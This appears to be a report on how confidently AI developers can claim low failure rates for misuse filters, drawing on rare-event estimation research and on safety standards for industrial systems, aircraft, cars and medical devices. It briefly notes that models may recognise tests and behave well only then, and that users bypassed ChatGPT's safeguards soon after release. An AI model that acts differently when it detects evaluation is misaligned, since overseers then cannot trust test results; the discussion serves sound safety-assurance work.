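Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the chance of a forbidden request getting past its filter is below 1 in 10,000. The remaining 1% covers the possibility that something is wrong with the argument itself. The test requests may have been too easy, or the released product may not be the one that the developer tested. If the developer knows nothing about the failure rate in that case, it can't exclude a filter that lets everything through. The overall chance that a forbidden request succeeds could then be as high as

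0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1%. That is a hundred times the rate in the claim, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. A more ambitious claim barely helps, since 99% confidence in a rate of one in a billion still leaves an overall chance of up to 1%. To bring the total down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need more than 99.99% confidence.

This is a worst case. If other evidence shows that the filter would block at least 99% of requests even if the main argument is wrong, the total falls to about 2 in 10,000. Such evidence, perhaps from a separate safeguard, can be more useful than another million tests of the same filter.

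The 99% in this calculation is a degree of belief that the claim is true, whereas the 99% from a zero-failure test is how often the method would reject a filter that is no better than the limit. Littlewood and Strigini preferred degrees of belief because these give a single probability for the event that matters, but calculating them requires a starting belief, and experts may start from different ones. The phrase "with 99% confidence" could have either meaning in a commitment that doesn't specify one.

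### Assumptions that AI systems break

The zero-failure formula assumes that trials are independent. AI testers often produce many requests by varying a few templates, and variants of one template may succeed or fail together. If they always do, 30,000 requests from 100 templates amount to only 100 independent trials, far too few to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

A language model can respond differently to the same request each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models. When they took only the most predictable answer to each question, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A test that asks each question once can therefore make a model look safe on a question that it would answer harmfully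 if asked repeatedly.

Small changes in wording can also affect the failure rate. In the same study, another model paraphrased the questions 25 times without trying to elicit harmful answers. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully was below one in a million, but for one of the paraphrases it was 19%. A failure rate is an average over a collection of requests, so it can change by orders of magnitude when the collection changes.

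Real use also changes over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them, which could invalidate a safety record that was accurate when compiled. People also find new uses for chatbots.

Fixing a failure found in testing also changes the model, so the earlier clean trials were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be to run the program for a long time again. On a strict reading, 29,956 clean trials would no longer count after the next update, so developers who update models frequently would have to repeat the test or justify carrying over old results.

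Attackers are a bigger problem than changing habits, because they look for failures. If a filter blocks 99.99% of a fixed set of requests, that rate holds only until someone finds a request that gets through and shares it. That request may then work almost every time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A developer can hire testers to behave like attackers, but the result then depends on the testers' skill, which the formula does not account for.

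Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which aircraft software could not do. More trials don't solve this problem, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, even a million clean trials show only how it behaves under testing.

At this scale an AI has to judge which answers are harmful, and its mistakes add another source of error. If the grader misses one harmful answer in five, the developer needs about 37,400 trials with no harmful answer detected, instead of 29,956, to support the same claim. This correction is easy if someone has measured the grader's error rate on the kinds of answer that matter.

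### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, even if it never did in practice. They converted each probability *p* to the score −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful output.

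In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, a forecasting method used 900 queries to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 queries was to produce a harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings for this task, the method underestimated this probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of the experiments defined "harmful output" as one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate, but a smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. The larger set of queries came from the same source as the smaller one, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for new kinds of use or against attackers who adapt.

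Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast but can be too imprecise for a commitment. If a developer promises 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 and its forecast is 1 in 50,000, a tenfold error would put the true risk at 1 in 5,000, twice the promised limit. The developer needs an upper bound on the risk, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as something they still have to add.

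Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of all answers sampled, estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

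Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered version to fail. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could estimate separately. For certain events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the true probability could then be anywhere from 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. A developer might multiply its estimate by 16 to be cautious, but that margin comes from a very small model, and nobody can check it directly on a frontier system whose true failure rate is unknown.

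These methods can also underestimate the risk. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that existing estimators are fragile for the rarest events and sometimes return zero, which may only mean that the search never found the failure. Estimates are more accurate for more common failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the kinds of question that cause failures. For models that fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times, it reports a standard error of about 1% of the estimated rate.

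Methods that alter the model need access to its weights, which an outside evaluator usually lacks. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altering the model by allocating more samples to unfinished answers that seem likely to turn out badly, but they still use the model's internal signals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only the model's answers. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long outputs, using as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method is therefore suitable for comparing two models but not for showing that either meets a promised rate.

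*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers use real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They take past conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. They count how often the new replies show a given kind of misbehaviour, and after release they compare the forecast with actual traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5 models, and that they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at usage data. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the paper's forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to gmagazine.

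The simulation deals with two of the broken assumptions. Its requests come from real users, and the models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in ordinary use. It works less well when a model uses tools, because the researchers have to reconstruct the files and websites the model would have encountered. Old conversations also can't contain attacks invented later. Eshra and colleagues note that the method can't measure the rates of very rare events. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had involved one model and shown no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3 in a million, which is far too high for a catastrophic harm in a product with billions of uses.

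Outside evaluators generally can't repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI acknowledges, often only the laboratories have the private conversations it requires. The company tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44, according to gmagazine. That is accurate enough to catch a developer whose forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, at least for misbehaviour common enough to appear in 100,000 conversations.

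## Functional safety: numerical targets for hardware, process rules for software

Engineers have certified chemical plants, aircraft and cars for decades without being able to test for the rarest failures. They set numerical limits on faults they could quantify, such as random hardware failures, and prescribed working methods for the rest, such as software faults. AI faults mostly belong to the second group.

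*Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to [its] inputs", as Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013) defines it. If a chemical reactor can overheat, a temperature sensor that triggers an emergency shutdown is a matter of functional safety, because it protects workers only if it works when the reactor overheats. A blast wall isn't, because it protects them without having to do anything. A chatbot's misuse filter is similar to the sensor.

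### From a hazard to an integrity level

The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It begins with a hazard analysis. Suppose the engineers find that without a shutdown system, the reactor would overheat and kill someone about once in 10 years. The risk reduction they need is the gap between this risk and a target level, shown in the ILO Encyclopaedia as a distance along a scale. If the target is one such accident in 1,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

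The engineers then turn the required reduction into a *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) illustrates quantitative and qualitative ways to choose the level, depending on the industry and circumstances. Each level permits a range of failure probabilities, which PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal devices, lists as follows.

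| Level | Low demand: average chance of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

"Low demand" means the plant needs the function at most once a year. The reactor's shutdown function is in that column, and a failure probability just under 1 in 100 puts it at level 2.

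The last step is to verify that the design reaches the level. The main worry is a sensor that gets stuck at a normal reading, because nobody notices until the next test or the next emergency. Suppose such dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and staff test the sensor once a year, so that the interval *T* is 8,760 hours. A failure can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability that the sensor is out of action when needed is therefore about

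λT / 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³.

This is within the level 2 band, and it would bring the accident rate down to about one in 1,140 years.

The result depends heavily on maintenance. With monthly tests, the same sensor has an average probability of failure of 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the band for level 3. With a test every two years, it drops to level 1. It also drops to level 1 if the yearly test finds only 90% of the dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden until staff replace the sensor after ten years, because the average probability rises to about 1.7 × 10⁻². A manufacturer that promises "SIL 2" is therefore relying on the plant's owner to test the sensor properly and on time.

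Adding a second sensor helps, but failures that disable both sensors limit the benefit. If either sensor can trigger the shutdown and they fail independently, the chance that both are out of action is about (λT)²/3, or 1 in 10,000. If 5% of failures hit both at once, such as from a flood or a bad batch of parts, those shared failures alone contribute 4.4 in 10,000.

### Why software gets methods instead of numbers

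These calculations work because hardware wears out or breaks at random, and manufacturers can count how often. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the first day and makes the program fail whenever it receives the input that triggers it. A second copy has the same mistake and fails at the same moment, so the share of failures that affect both copies rises from 5% to 100%.

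Functional safety engineers call such faults *systematic*. They include mistakes in specifications, hardware design and code. IEC 61508 addresses them by prescribing development methods that become more rigorous at higher levels. IEC (2010) shows the split between hardware and software in its summary of the standard's sixth part, where one annex explains how to quantify shared hardware failures and the next works through tables of software requirements for levels 2 and 3.

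"SIL 3 software" therefore means that the developers used the methods the standard prescribes for level 3, not that anyone has measured a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The level is a risk threshold for hardware but closer to a procedural duty for software. The engineering company ABB warns its customers that verification is "far more than a quantitative exercise", because the system's architecture and its *systematic capability*, roughly the rigour of its development, also count. IEC lists a third edition of the standard as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The new edition clarifies the difference between the integrity level a system requires and the systematic capability it has achieved.

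Process rules give an assessor something to check before release when failure rates are too low to test for, but nobody can say how much a given method lowers the chance of failure. IEC 61508 also sets minimum levels of independence for assessors, according to IEC's contents list, which most AI companies' policies do not.

### "Extremely improbable" in aviation

Aircraft regulators also combine numbers with methods. American regulations require that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause one. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), non-binding guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, explains the phrase and matches the severity of each failure to a permitted probability.

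| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

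The limit of one in a billion came from rough estimates. When British regulators drew up a safety standard for Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 and has kept them because the safety record has been acceptable.

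A failure is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen during the whole life of all aircraft of the type. For a large fleet, the numerical limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is weaker than this definition. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure at exactly that rate has a 26% chance of happening at least once. The FAA may also accept a calculated result up to three times the limit, and at three times the limit the chance is 59%.

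This is one reason it's good that the number isn't the whole test. The FAA says that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The ban on single failures applies almost regardless of probability, so a manufacturer can't justify a part whose failure would destroy the aircraft by calculating that it will hardly ever fail. The only exception is for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. For complex software, where testing every state is impossible, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which again means methods whose rigour depends on how severe a failure would be.

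### The wrong class on the 737 MAX

All of these requirements depend on putting the failure in the right class. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

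Boeing then had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. The FAA's limit for a major failure is 10,000 times looser than its limit for a catastrophic one. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force at the time, told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, but one faulty sensor didn't count as a threat to the aircraft if the crew could be relied on to recover.

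Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser (the adjustable part of the tail) as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. On the real flights, the same sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and airspeed and altitude alerts. On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 faced more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes before their aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the flight before the first crash and landed safely, but the NTSB found that even their response didn't match Boeing's assumptions. FAA (2022), the regulator's later review, lists safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands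 and how far it could move the stabiliser.

Nobody has a good way to estimate how often crews make mistakes. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly, although they should check this with pilots and, in complex cases, in simulators. They then in effect set the unknown probability of crew error to zero. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and one crew in ten fails to cope, fatal accidents occur once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

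An AI developer makes a similar decision when it judges that a model is below a capability threshold. Lighter safeguards then apply, and testing that they work as designed won't reveal whether the model needed stronger ones.

### "Unreasonable risk" on the road

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances, which is a qualitative test. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily people could control it. Assessing that last factor means predicting how people will react, the kind of judgement Boeing got wrong. The grades don't convert neatly into integrity levels, and the software company Perforce's *What Is IEC 61508?*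 offers only a rough comparison between grade D and SIL 3.

European law defines "unreasonable risk" more precisely for driverless vehicles. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and may use another measure if they can demonstrate that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

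The suggested figure and the definition can conflict. If human-driven shuttle buses on a route cause 0.5 deaths per 10 million hours, a driverless shuttle that causes one death per 10 million hours meets the figure but doubles the risk, so it is unreasonably dangerous under the definition.

The European figure and aviation's 10⁻⁹ measure different things, so the European figure is not simply a hundred times more lenient. The aviation limit applies to each failure condition, and with the 100 conditions originally assumed, the total is 10⁻⁷ catastrophic failures per flight hour. If everyone on board dies each time, a passenger's own risk from system failures is also 10⁻⁷ per hour. The European figure covers deaths from every cause, including those of pedestrians, for each hour that a vehicle operates. It is less than half the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about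 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour. A fleet of 10,000 driverless taxis, each working 3,000 hours a year, could cause three deaths a year without exceeding 10⁻⁷.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to the draft because it let manufacturers choose the safety level for their own vehicles. The group wanted the authorities to choose it. The final regulation still lets manufacturers choose, and the changes in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) do not alter this.

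The 2026 amendment goes further for automated valet parking. It prepares these systems for approval in unlimited numbers, replacing the previous limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, and the car must "avoid all collisions" with people or obstacles in its path. The requirements for other driverless vehicles are less absolute. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction on an urban or rural road, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The absolute wording for parking is plausible because the car may not exceed 30 km/h and can usually stop.

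### Standards for AI components

Neither half of IEC 61508 suits a trained AI model. The model's weights don't wear out, so its faults are systematic and the hardware formulas don't apply. The software rules are designed for programs that people write to meet a specification, which an assessor can check the code against. A language model's weights are learned in training rather than written by people, and "refuse harmful requests" is too vague to be a useful specification.

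Borrowing the numbers alone would be misleading. In the table, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is on the border between levels 3 and 4 only for functions needed at most once a year. A filter that receives a million forbidden requests a year and lets through 1 in 10,000 fails about once every 88 hours. By the high-demand column, this is more than 1,000 times too frequent even for level 1, although most of these failures would not lead to an attack.

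*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes risk factors and available methods for three uses of AI. First, AI may carry out the safety function itself, as when a neural network decides whether a person is standing too close to a robot. Second, AI may control the equipment while a conventional system keeps it safe, such as a light barrier that cuts the robot's power whenever someone crosses it. Third, engineers may use AI to help design and check a safety function that contains no AI.

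The light barrier is the easiest of these to certify, because it can have an integrity level however badly the AI behaves. This works if a simple device can recognise danger and there is a safe state to switch to. A chatbot could have a conventional limit on requests per user, but no simple device can tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Its misuse filter therefore has to be an AI that carries out the safety function itself.

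TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements that a developer could breach. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. The first is titled "Requirements", according to ISO/IEC. The second gives guidance on the same three uses of AI, and the third gives examples. The ISO/IEC project page shows that the third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In August 2026, the British standards body still listed TR 5469, published in 2024, as current.

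## Medical devices: "reasonable assurance" and acceptable risk

Medical device regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits, whereas aviation and car regulators mostly compare a risk with a limit. Surgery to fit a pacemaker can kill a patient, but a regulator may still approve the pacemaker because more patients would die without it.

### The American test

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, which include many that keep people alive, need approval before sale, and the manufacturer must show a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, a phrase also used in nuclear licensing. FDA (2012), an edition of the agency's device regulations, defines the safety and effectiveness standards in section 860.7. Reasonable assurance of safety requires valid scientific evidence that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks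 when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show the absence of "unreasonable risk". A device is effective if it will give clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population".

A device can therefore injure some patients and still be safe in the legal sense. The definition sets no maximum injury rate or confidence level, so most of its strictness comes from the rules on evidence. The FDA accepts controlled trials, some weaker kinds of study, well-documented case histories and significant experience with a device already on the market. It doesn't accept isolated case reports or unsubstantiated opinions as proof of safety, but may consider them when identifying a device whose safety is questionable. The same rule would suit AI. For example, one published jailbreak is a good reason to investigate a misuse filter,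 even though reports from a thousand users who never saw the filter fail would be poor evidence that it works.

Proof of effectiveness normally requires a well-controlled study with a stated objective, a method of selecting suitable subjects and a comparison group. That group may be untreated patients, patients given a placebo or an existing treatment, or past patients with recorded outcomes. The manufacturer must test a standardised version of the device and supply all this evidence itself.

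### Less certainty before approval, more data afterwards

The FDA requires more certainty for some devices than for others. The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) explains that the agency may accept more uncertainty when the illness is serious, the alternatives are poor, patients are willing to take the chance, or the disease is too rare for a large trial. The agency also considers whether the manufacturer can realistically collect the missing data after approval. The main candidates for this flexibility are "breakthrough" devices for serious conditions with unmet needs and devices for small groups of patients.

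The guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical device for a condition that has resisted other treatments. The FDA wants evidence that the device helps more than 70% of patients, and 74% of trial patients improve. The number of patients the trial needs depends on the required confidence.

| Confidence that the success rate exceeds 70% | Patients needed | Highest chance that a device with a true rate of 70% passes | Extra conditions after approval |
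|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 535 | 2.5% | None |
| 95% | 385 | 5% | A modest further study |
| 80% | 125 | 20% | Robust data collection, for example through a patient registry |

Every row uses the same 70% threshold, with a different confidence level. Lowering the confidence level from 97.5% to 80% cuts the number of patients needed by more than three-quarters, but makes a device that just misses the threshold up to eight times as likely to pass. The FDA notes that these sample sizes don't account for statistical power. If the true success rate is 74%, a trial of any of these sizes has only about an even chance of succeeding, so a sensible manufacturer would recruit more patients.

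The agency stresses that the figures are illustrations rather than policy, that the most uncertain case would be rare, and that the legal standard stays the same. This is correct, but it means two devices can both have "reasonable assurance" when there is much less confidence behind one than the other. That matters to patients, and also to courts, because federal approval can limit lawsuits over a device.

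The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group, warned that the draft guidance could "further lower the already-too-low standards" for approving devices (CSPI, 2018). The best argument for the FDA's approach is that waiting also harms patients. If a condition has no treatment, someone who would benefit from the device goes without it while the manufacturer recruits another 410 people. This argument depends on the later study taking place, and the FDA admits that recruiting for such studies is difficult because patients can get an approved device without joining one.

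The agency therefore attaches conditions to the approval. It can set a deadline for the data, list the study on its website and require the label to mention the study. It generally plans to schedule a public meeting of outside advisers soon after the deadline, and to cancel the meeting if the data raise no questions. It can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer doesn't provide the data. An AI company that releases a model on thin evidence could also promise to provide data later, but someone would need the power to withdraw the model if the company didn't.

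### Europe and "as far as possible"

European law adds a duty that the American test lacks. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", which could oblige them to keep improving a device whose benefits already outweighed its risks. Most manufacturers followed ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that let them set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Its guidance described reducing risks until they were "as low as reasonably practicable", the idea behind the British employer's duty in *Edwards*.

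The two phrases can lead to different designs. Suppose a second sensor would double the price of an infusion pump and prevent one minor overdose in a million uses. The manufacturer could leave the sensor out under "reasonably practicable" because its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but would have to include it under a literal reading of "as far as possible".

The difference became a practical problem in 2012, when the European standards bodies issued a new edition, EN ISO 14971:2012. They left the main text unchanged but added annexes listing seven points on which it fell short of the European directives. One was that "as low as reasonably practicable" involves economic considerations, which the directives did not allow. According to the annexes, manufacturers also couldn't disregard negligible risks or count warnings to users as a reduction in risk. Following a European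 harmonised standard normally lets a manufacturer presume that it complies with the law the standard covers, but manufacturers could not rely on this standard alone for the seven points.

No court had ruled on the point. The annexes reflected the European Commission's view of the directives, and five years earlier the Commission had lost its case against the same British phrase in workplace law. The Commission's reading was closer to the text, but it set no limit on how far manufacturers had to reduce risk, because spending more money can nearly always make a device slightly safer.

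The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 supplied one. It kept the requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" but defined this as going as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The pump's manufacturer can therefore leave out the second sensor if it would set off false alarms that interrupt treatment, but not simply because it is expensive. The Regulation also requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits.

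Under the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers still write their own policy on acceptable risk. A note lists both "as low as reasonably practicable" and the Regulation's wording as possible approaches, so a company selling in Europe can choose the one European law requires. In 2022 the Commission recognised the European version as a harmonised standard under the Regulation. Cost probably still has some influence, because the Regulation requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a safeguard too expensive for anyone to use is unlikely to become part of it.

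### What the IDx-DR trial established

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and reports whether the disease is more than mild. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, so its maker, IDx, wanted ordinary clinic staff to be able to run the test.

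The authorisation relied on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers at a specialist centre graded them by majority vote without seeing the AI's output. IDx paid for the trial and some of the investigators worked for it, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end.

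The main measures were *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The investigators set a null hypothesis for each measure in advance, a level of performance that the trial had to rule out with 97.5% confidence. They also set a higher target for each. The trial would succeed only if it ruled out both null hypotheses.

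| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both intervals lie entirely above the level to rule out, so the trial passed. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that the system exceeded its targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The whole interval for specificity is above its target, but for sensitivity only the best estimate is, and the data are compatible with a true sensitivity of 82%. With the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed around 1,000 participants with the disease, about five times as many as it had, to show with the same confidence that sensitivity exceeds 85%.

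By a simple binomial test, the system could have passed on sensitivity by detecting 161 of the 198 participants with the disease, or 81%. It detected 173. A company could describe this trial by saying "our system met its 85% target" or "we are 97.5% confident that sensitivity is above 75%", but the statistical test was designed to support only the second claim.

The system cleared 581 participants, but 25 of them, about one in 23, had more than mild retinopathy. Most of these 25 were in the less dangerous stages, and the system flagged everyone with the most advanced form. But it missed 3 of the 19 people whose separate scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

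These figures come from the 819 participants whose results the investigators could fully analyse. Another 73 completed the procedures but had no usable result. Of these, 40 lacked a complete expert grading. When the investigators assumed the AI was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which is below the target but still high enough to rule out 75%. The AI rejected the other 33 participants' images as too poor to use, and ten of those participants had the disease. Counting those ten as misses gives a sensitivity of about 83%. Under the label, however, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so in practice they should not be told they are clear of the disease.

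An almost identical system had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, meaning it missed 3% of cases. The system used in the clinics missed about 13%. The investigators attribute the difference to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selective group of patients. AI developers who estimate a failure rate on a convenient test set should expect a similar drop in performance.

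The FDA accepted a miss rate of 13% because it concluded that the device's probable benefits outweighed its probable risks, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The agency reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed, and that a false alarm leads only to an eye examination the patient should have had anyway. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33% to 73% of cases, but the trial didn't test doctors alongside the AI, so it can't show that the AI outperforms them.

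The FDA also set rules for later devices of this type. Manufacturers must report a confidence interval for every performance measure, including on the label. They may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification. Many AI safety tests would meet neither requirement.

### Keeping the assurance valid when the model changes

The trial tested one fixed version of the software. Retraining could make the system better or worse, and requiring a new FDA submission for every significant update would discourage improvements. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get approval for specified updates in advance. Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve such plans in December 2022.

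FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It sets the test methods and pass marks before the update exists. A plan for a retinal scanner might allow the company to support a new camera if sensitivity on fresh images is above 75% with 97.5% confidence. The company can then release an update that passes without asking FDA again. If the update fails, the old version stays in use.

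The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends limiting it to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The FDA will also consider updates that the software makes automatically, but prefers limits on how far they can go. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", so the agency can seize it or seek a court order. The manufacturer's promise to follow a written procedure, which the regulator has approved in advance, is therefore enforceable.

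A good plan has to address repeated testing. If a manufacturer tests 20 versions that each fall just short of the standard, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test data creates a different problem, because developers can gradually tailor the model to it. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the data used in training and tuning, but the manufacturer should also limit and record its attempts.

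IDx-DR had an early form of this arrangement, a protocol that specified how large a change would require a new submission. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a later version of the device went through such a submission. Its sensitivity was 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the original, and the share of patients for whom it gave a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%.

The current AI guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) is a draft that covers every type of device, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version among the agency's priorities for the year ending September 2026. Dabek and colleagues examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers don't use the plans, according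 to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### What frontier AI lacks

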